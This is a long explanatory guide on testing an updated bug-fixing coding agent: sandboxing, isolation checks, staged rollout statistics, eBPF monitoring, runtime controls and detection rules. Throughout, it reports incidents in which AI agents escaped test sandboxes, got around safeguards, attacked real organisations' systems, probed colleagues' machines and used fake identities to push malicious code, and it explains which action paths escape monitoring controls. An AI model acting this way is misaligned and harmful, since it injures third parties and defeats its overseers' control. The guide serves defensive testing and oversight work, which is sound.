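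Of the three methods, only this one lets the programmer see what version 2's own commands do. If a command deletes the wrong directory, the directory disappears from the copy.

A sandbox needs several layers of protection because any one of them may fail. Qi and colleagues list minimal permissions, narrowly limited credentials and execution sandboxes together as controls on an agent's tools. Suppose someone leaves open a network route to the real code host. Version 2 can then reach the host, but it cannot change the shared code if the sandbox holds no working token.

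| Layer | Setting for version 2's trial | Check from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A separate virtual machine, an account without administrator rights, and limits on memory and running time | Try an administrator's command and exceed the time limit |
| File system | A copy of the repository, with no access to the host machine's files | Try to read a marker file on the host and to write outside the copy |
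| Network | No outside connection except to the model's provider | Try to reach a forbidden test server |
| Credentials | No real tokens or keys | Search files and settings for them, and try to log in to the real code host |

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. A container, a lighter kind of isolation, shares its host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container. For the network and credential layers, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cybersecurity tests allow a connection only to the model's own interface and keep the access keys outside the environment. For the bug-report agent, a small gateway outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so that no command inside the sandbox can read it.

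Stand-ins respond only as the team has programmed them to, and the agent may notice that they aren't real. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of trajectories from traditional evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulations built from real conversations. The team should therefore use real bug reports, with personal details removed, rather than invented ones. Hostile code in a library may also detect a sandbox or delay its attack, so a trial without incident does not show that the new release is safe.

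### Checking isolation before the run

The programmer tests what the sandbox actually blocks, because its settings page shows only what someone intended it to block. The programmer starts the sandbox exactly as it will be started for the trial and runs a short script inside it under version 2's account. The script tries to connect to a test server that the team owns, first by name and then by numerical address, since a rule that blocks name lookups may leave direct connections open. It then tries the real code host, the bug tracker and the company's internal network. Every attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log. The firewall and its log belong outside the sandbox, where version 2 cannot change them.

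A connection from inside the sandbox might fail only because the test server is down, so the programmer makes the same connection from outside, where it should succeed. The programmer also confirms that the permitted connection to the model's provider works from inside. If the log is missing a blocked attempt, the team could miss a real one during the trial. The script then runs the remaining checks in the table. If any forbidden action succeeds, the trial does not start. The team repeats the script before every trial because a colleague's change to the company network can open a route out of the sandbox even when version 2 has not changed.

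Anthropic also advises its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways, including ones outside the permitted scope. For the bug-report agent, this means checking that the tests can run without the network.

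These checks can find an open route but not every unknown flaw. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

That incident led Anthropic to examine its own tests, where it found a much simpler failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which had built the environments, assumed that the environments had no internet access, and the prompts told the models so, but the connection was open. In six runs, three models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the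 most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

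In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set that its review had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. A firewall log would have been simpler to check, because it records connections to outside addresses regardless of what the model wrote about them.

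When Anthropic resumed its evaluations, it moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Prompts must now state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that may turn out to be false.

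Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. It later found that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model involved, Mythos 5, still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In every case, the newer models first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

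## How much real work should it get, and when may the test widen?

Version 2 should start with so little real work that the team could accept the consequences if every task went wrong. The programmer then gives it more work in stages, each time only after it has met criteria the team wrote down before the test began. Replay and sandboxed trials cannot replace live testing, because some failures appear only in real use.

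### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI monitored the model during limited internal use and found unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

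Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, while the task's own instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. After an hour, the model got past the sandbox's restrictions and opened a public pull request. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got around a safeguard that had blocked it, while openly telling the user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

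OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It says that improving the model's results on these led to safer behaviour in later use. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

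OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started another agent session in a less restricted mode than the job required. In another, it explored other machines assigned to its user and tried for no good reason to get into colleagues' machines, but failed. It also issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on one machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

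In this report on its own model, OpenAI chose the examples, rated their severity and published no figures for sessions, failures or false alarms, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Another team might rate the last missed case as more severe, because only a timeout kept the command from running. OpenAI also notes that a model does not always repeat its earlier action in a replay, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

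Anthropic seems to have had a similar experience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use agents built on Mythos Preview more widely. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, because long trajectories on networked systems are hard to test in 24 hours.

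### Setting limits on the test

The expected harm from a live test is roughly the number of tasks, times the chance that a task goes wrong, times the damage when it does. Nobody knows that chance at the start, because the test is meant to measure it. The programmer can control the number of tasks and much of the possible damage, and the damage often matters more. A version that handles 1% of bug reports but can delete the shared repository is more dangerous than one that handles half of them but can only open pull requests.

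For the bug-report agent, the team might begin with these limits:

| Limit | Setting at the start | Where the team enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 20 reports in total, one at a time | The program that hands out reports |
| Users | Reports from employees only | The same program |
| Permissions | The restricted account from the review, and a person approves each shell command | The operating system and the harness |
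| Spending | A fixed sum for each report and for the whole test | The gateway that forwards requests to the model |
| Duration | 30 minutes per report, in working hours only | A timer that the agent cannot change |
| Reversible actions only | Draft pull requests in a private repository, with no outside messages and no deletions beyond the agent's own branch | The code host's settings and the network rules |

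An agent's budget can cover more than money, and Qi and colleagues include limits on text, time and energy. The budget must also count any sessions the agent starts, or the agent could exceed it by handing work to a copy of itself. A time limit restrains persistence in particular. OpenAI's model needed an hour to get past its sandbox, so a 30-minute limit would have stopped that run before it succeeded, although another run might have succeeded sooner.

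Whether an action is reversible depends on who sees it before the team undoes it. OpenAI quickly closed the public pull request, which contained a new technique for a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. By then other contestants had read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The technique's spread did no harm, but a customer's personal details in a public pull request would be just as hard to take back, so the bug-report agent starts in a private repository.

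Every limit also narrows what the test can show. If only employees file reports, the team learns nothing about how version 2 reacts to hostile text from strangers. If a person approves every command, the team learns what version 2 proposes but not how well it works unattended. The programmer should therefore relax one limit at a time and treat earlier results as weak evidence of how version 2 will behave after each change.

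### Why both versions must run at the same time

In a canary release, a small program randomly assigns each incoming report to one of the two versions, for instance sending one in four to version 2. Both versions then work on the same code during the same weeks, with the same outside services.

Without this arrangement, the programmer could not separate the effect of the update from other changes. Suppose version 1 fixed 80% of the bugs it was given in September and version 2 fixed 70% in October. If the company launched a new product in October whose bugs were harder to fix, version 1 might have fixed only 65% that month, which would make version 2 the better version despite its lower rate.

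Random assignment matters because people tend to give an untested version the easy work, which inflates its results. If some reports are too risky for version 2, the programmer removes them first and assigns the rest at random, so that both versions draw on the same pool. Each report stays with the version that started working on it. The versions can still affect each other because they edit the same code, so the program should send closely related reports to the same version.

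Running two versions side by side can also keep an update from interrupting agents midway through a task. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated Claude Research, a system of agents that search for information, by keeping the old and new versions running together and gradually moving the work over. Anthropic did this to avoid interruptions, not to compare the versions, but a team can use the same arrangement for both.

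Giving the updated agent a small share of the work is safer, but the test takes longer. Suppose version 1 fails to fix 20% of bugs and version 2 fails to fix 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 290 reports for each version. If 100 suitable reports arrive each week, version 2 would take nearly three months to handle 290 if it gets a quarter of them, and about six weeks if it gets half.

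### What a test without failures proves

Serious failures should be much rarer than ordinary ones, so a short test may not contain any. If it doesn't, the programmer needs to know how high the rate of serious failures could still be.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small tests, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is still about 3/300, or 1%.

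The same formula gives the chance that a rare failure would have appeared at least once. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, that chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 runs.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 failure would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

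At 100 reports a week, a failure rate of 1% would mean about one serious failure a week, so 300 clean runs may be too few to justify giving version 2 dangerous permissions. The calculation assumes that the team notices every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 apparently clean runs.

Some failures are too rare for any practical trial to catch reliably. In the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of the six. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 55,000 runs.

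That average is also misleading because the failures were concentrated. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that all the incidents, including a fourth it found later, happened in evaluations built by a single partner. The risk in those environments was much higher than one in 23,500, and in sealed environments it was probably lower.

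### Why similar tasks count for less

The rule of three treats every run as separate evidence. Suppose the 300 reports describe only 30 problems, with ten reports about each. If version 2 always handles reports about the same problem the same way, the team has in effect tested it only 30 times, and the failure rate across problems could be as high as 10%, not 1%.

Most cases lie in between. If reports come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), n reports carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 reports carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5%. A team will rarely know the correlation in advance, but it can count different problems as well as reports, and avoid padding the test by running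 the same report many times. Repeated runs show how much version 2 varies on that report, but little about how it handles other reports.

### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

A programmer who watches a live test will naturally check the results as they come in. If any check can decide the test, each extra check raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Suppose the two versions are equally good and the programmer calls a difference real when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With a single comparison at the end, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. The risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced comparisons and about 19% with ten.

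A sequential test prevents this by setting a stricter threshold for each look, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm to no more than 5%. The simplest way is to divide the risk equally, so a team that plans five looks can require significance at the 1% level each time. More refined designs detect real differences a little sooner, but they also require the team to plan the looks in advance.

A team impatient to widen the test can make the opposite mistake and pass an unreliable version. Suppose the team wants 300 clean runs and starts a new batch whenever one contains a failure, without fixing anything. A version that fails once in 100 runs has only a 5% chance of passing any one batch, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. The failed batches must therefore count as evidence. A rule that ends the test for good at the first serious failure doesn't need a stricter threshold,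 because checking results early can only stop the version.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A case from July 2026 illustrates both the arithmetic and its limits. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, asked agents built on seven models to break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

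Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). But one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The overall rate also combines models that behaved very differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs, though by the rule of three their rate could be as high as about 7%. A programmer deciding whether to widen a test needs the rate for the exact version under test rather than an average across several models.

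The test conditions make it unwise to apply these rates to ordinary work. The task was to attack a network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block misuse. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the only intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs.

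Willison considers the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions made such attacks possible but do not fully explain them, because AISI notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Newer models did much better in follow-up studies that AISI and Anthropic published in October. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were more careful because they recognised they were being tested.

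The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but AISI noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour. Willison reproduces a timeline of the most serious case, which covers 34.5 hours, and XenoSpectrum reports that the agent continued until it used up its text allowance. A smaller allowance would have ended the run earlier. If AISI had run the agents in small batches and checked each batch before starting the next, it might also have caught the problem before later agents could build on it.

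### Written criteria for the bug-report agent

The team writes its criteria before version 2 receives its first report, because it is tempting to reclassify a failure as minor once version 2 has done a lot of good work. The criteria define a serious failure by what version 2 attempts. Trying to write directly to the shared code, read a credential, contact a forbidden address or delete something outside its own branch counts, even if a safeguard blocks the attempt or the command times out.

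With 100 suitable reports a week, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Version 2's work | Length | Rate of serious failures still possible after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One report at a time, and a person approves each shell command | 20 reports | 14% |
| 2 | One report at a time, without approvals but with a person watching | 20 reports | 14% |
| 3 | A quarter of the suitable reports | 100 reports, about four weeks | 3% |
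| 4 | Half of the suitable reports | 300 reports, about six weeks | 1% |

The rates in the last column are calculated as if the reports were independent, so they could be higher if many reports describe the same problem. The first 20 reports do not count towards the second stage, because the agent may act differently when nobody has to approve its commands.

The programmer may widen the test once version 2 has completed every report in the stage without a serious failure and a colleague has audited the logs. The programmer must stop the test after any serious failure, or if the logs or alerts stop working. Any change made to repair the fault creates a new version, which starts again at the first stage. If nobody can find the cause, the team should keep version 1, because the failure could recur.

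For ordinary quality, the team decides how much worse version 2 could be and still be tolerable, say 10 percentage points, and requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie below that. If version 1 fails to fix 60 of its 300 bugs in the fourth stage, version 2 may fail on at most 70. Finding no significant difference between the versions is not enough, since a test with 20 reports would seldom find one even if version 2 were clearly worse. The programmer checks the interval once, at the end, but also tests after every 60 reports whether version 2 is worse at the 1% significance level, and stops early if it is.

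These rules would stop most bad versions, but not all. A version that fails seriously once in 100 reports would have about a 1% chance of handling all 440 without a serious failure. For a version that fails once in 1,000, the chance is about 64%. If that version then handled all 100 reports a week, it would cause a serious failure roughly every ten weeks. The limits on the shell's account, the network and direct writes to the shared code therefore stay in place after the test, even as the agent's share of tasks grows. Accepting reports from the public is a separate decision and needs a new test, because none of the 440 reports came from a stranger.

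## What should the programmer watch while the agent runs?

While version 2 works on real bug reports, the programmer should watch what the agent writes about its work and what its processes do on the machine. The first, the application view, comes from the harness and contains the prompts, the model's stated reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The second, the system view, comes from the operating system and contains the processes started, the files opened, the network connections, and the accounts, credential files, memory and processor time used.

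The application view explains the purpose of an action. If version 2 edits a file, the programmer can read which bug it was trying to fix. The programmer can also read the outside text that reached the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for commands in material that should contain only data, such as a tool's output, because hostile instructions often arrive that way. But the harness records only what passes through it. A shell command can start other programs, and the harness receives only the text returned at the end. The model's stated reasoning may also be incomplete, as OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol suggested.

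The system view covers those other programs but doesn't show why they do what they do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up code but follows hidden instructions on a web page and inserts a backdoor. The application view shows a script running successfully and the system view shows a shell writing to a file, neither of which looks unusual by itself.

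### System calls and eBPF

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a request to the kernel, called a system call. On Linux, *execve* starts a program, *openat* opens a file and *connect* opens a connection. When version 2 runs the tests, the shell creates a child process, the child uses *execve* to become the test runner, and the test runner uses *openat* to open each test file. The kernel can identify the process that made each call and its parent process, so the programmer can arrange a record of these calls as a tree of all the activity the agent started.

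eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) is a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Developers first used it to filter network traffic. To record activity, an administrator attaches an eBPF program to a chosen point, such as the start of *execve*. The kernel first verifies that the program will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't. From then on, the program runs whenever any process reaches that point, and it passes the details to a recorder outside the kernel.

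This arrangement suits testing updates because it requires no change to the agent. The programmer can use the same recorder for versions 1 and 2 and compare their records directly, and an edit to the harness cannot remove the recorder. An agent with administrator rights could still switch it off, so neither the harness's account nor the restricted account should have those rights.

### How AgentSight joins the two views

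AgentSight, an open-source tool, uses eBPF to collect both the agent's system calls and its conversation with its model, and matches the two. The conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches to functions in the encryption library and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. Other eBPF programs record the system calls. A filter in the kernel discards calls from processes that do not descend from the agent, which keeps most of the machine's background activity out of the record.

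AgentSight then looks for the system calls that resulted from each of the model's responses. It traces each process back to the agent through the process tree and looks for calls made within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. It also compares the text of the response with the details of the calls, since a file name or address that appears in both probably links them. Finally, a second language model reads the matched record and writes an explanation with a confidence score. This analysis runs in the background to avoid delaying the agent, so the explanation may arrive after the action it concerns.

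Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight in three cases. In the first, they asked an agent to build a program, and hidden text on a web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the record a high-confidence attack score. In the second case, an agent repeated a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model traced the loop to the tool error. In the third, six agents worked on the same code. The record still had 3,153 events after merging, and it showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

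These cases show what the tool can detect, but not how reliably. They include only one attack, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model flags harmless work.

The overhead test ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling a project took 0.4% longer. The advertised overhead of less than 3% is the average of these figures. The 4.9% amounts to about one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs. The overhead is probably small, but three runs are too few to measure it precisely.

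### One action in both views

Suppose version 2 has edited some code and now wants to test it. The programmer has approved the command, and the two views record the following:

| Time | Application view | System view |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | The model writes "I'll run the tests to confirm the fix" and requests the test command | No event |
| 10:42:08 | The harness starts the command | A shell starts under the restricted account and starts the test runner |
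| 10:42:09 | No event | The test runner opens files in the repository and starts a child process |
| 10:42:31 | No event | The child process tries to connect to an unknown host, and the firewall refuses |
| 10:42:40 | The result arrives: all tests passed | The test runner exits normally |

A programmer watching only the application view would conclude that the fix works and move on. The system view alone would show the connection, but not that the agent was supposed to be running tests, which should need no network.

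The connection could still have an innocent cause. The tests may use a package that checks for updates whenever it starts, or version 2 may have written a test that downloads a file. But hostile code may also be trying to send data out. The programmer first checks which program the child process ran and which files it opened. If version 2 edited one of those files a few minutes earlier, the application view contains the edit and the model's stated reason for it. If not, the programmer looks for the same connection in version 1's records. The test stops during this investigation because the team's criteria count the attempt as a serious failure, even though the firewall blocked it.

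This example also shows a weakness in AgentSight's matching. The connection came 24 seconds after the model's response, far outside the half-second window, and the host's address did not appear in the response, so only the process tree links the two. The tree proves only that the test command led to the connection, although Zheng and colleagues write that their three signals together can "definitively establish" cause. The programmer cannot tell from the tree whether the model intended the connection.

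### What belongs on the screen

Even a short build produces thousands of system calls, too many for anyone to read as they happen. The screen should instead show the current bug report, the latest tool call and its stated purpose, and a short list of system events. An event belongs on the list if it could cause harm that is hard to undo, cross one of the test's limits, or leave the programmer unable to see what the agent is doing.

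| Event | Why it belongs on the screen |
|---|---|
| A new process, with its full command, its account and its parent | A harmless-looking shell command can start something else |
| An attempted connection, with its destination and the firewall's response | Nobody can call back data that has left the company |
| The opening of a file that holds credentials | Whoever has the token can act outside the agent's limits |
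| A write outside the agent's copy of the repository, or to files that the pull request will not include | A colleague who reviews the pull request will never see it |
| A change to the agent's own instructions, settings or monitoring | It can alter everything the agent does afterwards |
| A process that continues after its command has finished, or a new scheduled job | It can act later, when nobody connects it with the agent |
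| The start of another agent session | Work may continue outside the records of the first session |
| Spending, memory use and repeated identical tool calls | A stuck agent can use up its budget without doing anything forbidden |
| The time of the last event and the number of lost events | An empty screen may mean that the recorder has failed |

File reads and writes are easy to overlook because they seem routine. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read most files that its user can, because compilers and other tools need files from outside the repository. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that these may include settings files containing access keys. It also warns that an agent could alter an installed package in a folder ignored by Git, the program that tracks changes to the code. The change might not appear in Git's list of modified files, and the altered package could later run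 outside the sandbox when the user's editor loads it. The programmer should therefore get the list of changed files from the system view, not from Git.

Instruction files need similar attention because a coding agent usually trusts them. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which malicious code changed such a file, and the summary of the resulting pull request didn't mention what the agent had added.

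Some of these events should also trigger an alert or a pause, under rules the team sets separately. The remaining detail goes into the record for later audit.

### Which actions do controls actually check?

A display can only show events that its software receives. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) studied this problem in *guardscope* for runtime controls, which are programs that check an agent's actions and may refuse them. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a background program or a job handed to the system's scheduler. They then worked out which paths each of eight arrangements would cover, including one with no control.

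In theory, a gateway for remote tool traffic always checks only one of the 15 paths. The harness's own permission system checks five, and adding the gateway does not raise that number. A control in the kernel checks 13. It misses actions that stay entirely within the harness's memory, and it may miss jobs the agent leaves with the scheduler, depending on how the team sets it up.

Five paths escape every control outside the kernel: operations that the harness's own code performs directly, such as writing a file; connections through a helper program on the same machine; scheduled jobs; background processes that keep running after their command ends; and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. The screen therefore needs entries for these background processes and for scheduled jobs. Scheduled jobs are especially hard to track with a recorder like AgentSight, which follows the agent's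 process tree, because the scheduler starts them rather than the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues also built each arrangement and ran 15 test actions through it, while a separate eBPF recorder established what happened. They replayed fixed actions instead of letting a model choose, so they could test every arrangement on the same ones. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials without a tool call.

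The harness's permissions combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel control, a program called ActPlane, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and blocking one by ending a process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and a network message of a type it does not yet cover. The two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions between them, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

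ActPlane's result is well short of what a kernel control should achieve in theory, because such a control covers only the system calls its developers chose to hook. The theoretical figures are only partly tested, since the 15 test actions used just four of the 15 paths. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that the control had a chance to decide on an action, so a control with a bad rule can check an action and still allow it.

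For the bug-report agent, these results favour using both kinds of control and recorder. The harness can identify the tool, its arguments and the bug report the agent was working on, while kernel records contain none of these and usually no file contents either. Before each run of the experiment, Toyoda and colleagues attempted one action that the control had to refuse, and they started only after the refusal had appeared in the log. The programmer can take the same precaution before version 2 receives its first report of the day, by repeating the forbidden connection from the sandbox check and waiting for it to appear on the screen.

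### Remote tools and encrypted traffic

The harness and the kernel record only what happens on the team's own machines. When version 2 opens a pull request, the code host processes it on its own servers. The harness records the request and the reply, and the kernel records a connection. Anything else the host did, such as starting an automated build or notifying customers, appears only in the host's audit log, so the programmer should keep that log open during the test. The audit log is also the better record of credential use. The kernel can record that a process opened the file containing the token, but if the token leaks, only the code host can record its use from another machine.

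Some companies don't provide such a log for their remote tools. The team knows what it sent and what came back, but can't check what else the tool did. For a live test, it is safer to leave such a tool out or give it a read-only credential.

A kernel record can show which host version 2 connected to, but encryption hides what it sent. If version 2 connected to the code host, the programmer cannot tell from the record whether it sent a pull request or a file of customer details. A list of approved destinations does not solve this, because version 2 can still send private data to an approved one.

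AgentSight's method recovers the text if the program uses an encryption library that AgentSight can attach to. For version 2's exchanges with its model, the team can more simply log them at the gateway that forwards the requests. Both methods also capture passwords and personal details, so the records need protection.

### Work handed to other agents

An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. If the subagent runs on the same machine, the system view still covers its commands, but the decision to create it may be made elsewhere. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, describes a mode in which OpenAI's service creates subagents and carries messages between them. The developer's program receives a notice of these actions but does not execute them, so the kernel on the developer's machine has no new process to record. By default, only three subagents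 can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total number an agent can create or on the number of layers.

According to an analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, the harness's permissions cover a subagent only if it runs its tools through the same part of the harness as the main agent or inherits the same settings.

A 2026 change to Codex made delegation harder to follow. Until then, a developer could open the local session history and read what the main agent had told a subagent to do. In *Regression*, a bug report on GitHub, ignatremizov traced the loss of this record to a change that OpenAI merged on June 5. Vaughan (2026), who runs a website about Codex, explains that the model now returns the instruction already encrypted. Codex passes it on and saves the encrypted text, but leaves the readable field empty. The developer can't read the instruction, but OpenAI can, because its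 servers decrypt it when they deliver it to the subagent.

A tool like AgentSight would not recover the instruction sent to the subagent. It can undo the connection's encryption, but the message inside has a second layer of encryption that only OpenAI can remove. The developer can still see the commands the subagent runs on their machine. But if the subagent deletes the wrong files, the developer cannot tell whether it misread a sensible instruction or followed a bad one, and those faults need different fixes.

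The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in July that encryption was compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while the smaller Luna still used readable instructions and GPT-5.5 had apparently gone back to them. A team could therefore lose its readable record of these instructions just by changing the model. Some developers also reported that delegation failed because the subagent's instructions could not be decrypted.

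OpenAI has not explained the change. The Decoder considers it plausible that OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training models on the instructions, or to avoid storing readable text on its servers. Neither reason would obviously rule out the bug report's request to keep a readable copy on the developer's own machine, although that copy would again give competitors material to train on. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the request and said the protocol was still under development.

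The bug report was still open on July 27, according to a later post by Vaughan (2026). In September, OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API, a separate product, still listed encrypted content exchanged between agents, alongside ordinary text. There is no public sign that OpenAI has reversed the change in Codex, but this evidence doesn't establish what the current release does. A team that uses Codex can check by having the main agent give a subagent a harmless task containing an unusual phrase, then searching the local session history for that phrase. It should repeat the check after every update to Codex or its model.

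The bug-report agent has its own harness and doesn't need subagents, so the programmer turns delegation off for the live test. If the team wants delegation later, the harness can create the subagents itself and log each instruction before sending it.

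## How are dangerous departures told apart from ordinary variation?

An updated agent will behave differently from the previous version even when nothing is wrong, so a difference alone is no reason to stop the test. Teams use three kinds of detection to find dangerous differences. A fixed rule flags actions forbidden in advance, a baseline comparison flags behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and a second AI model reads the trajectory and judges whether the actions fit the task.

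All three methods could have flagged the test runner's attempt to reach an unknown host. A rule check could have flagged it because the team prohibited outside connections, a baseline comparison because version 1's tests never contacted that host, and a second model because running the tests should need no network.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code can check, such as "the restricted account never opens an outside connection". The check is fast and takes little compute, and the programmer can see exactly why an alert appeared. But people have to write and maintain the rules, and they can't foresee everything. Claude Code has an auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission with automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this mode suspends any of the user's rules that would let arbitrary commands run unchecked,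 but the company admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Rules can also flag a lot of ordinary work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each of which requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or moving money. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads can contain hidden text meant to redirect it. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky kind of action, including legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

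In the banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved transfers flagged 44% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, against transfers to payees missing from the account's earlier records, flagged 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. The banking sample had only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. Because this rule relies on the account's records, an attacker who can write into them may be able to defeat it.

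### One approval for each push

Suppose the team later lets the bug-report agent push changes to the main branch, the shared copy of the code, provided that a colleague approves each change first. An obvious rule is that an approval must have occurred at some point before any push. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the rule is:

□(push → ◆approved)

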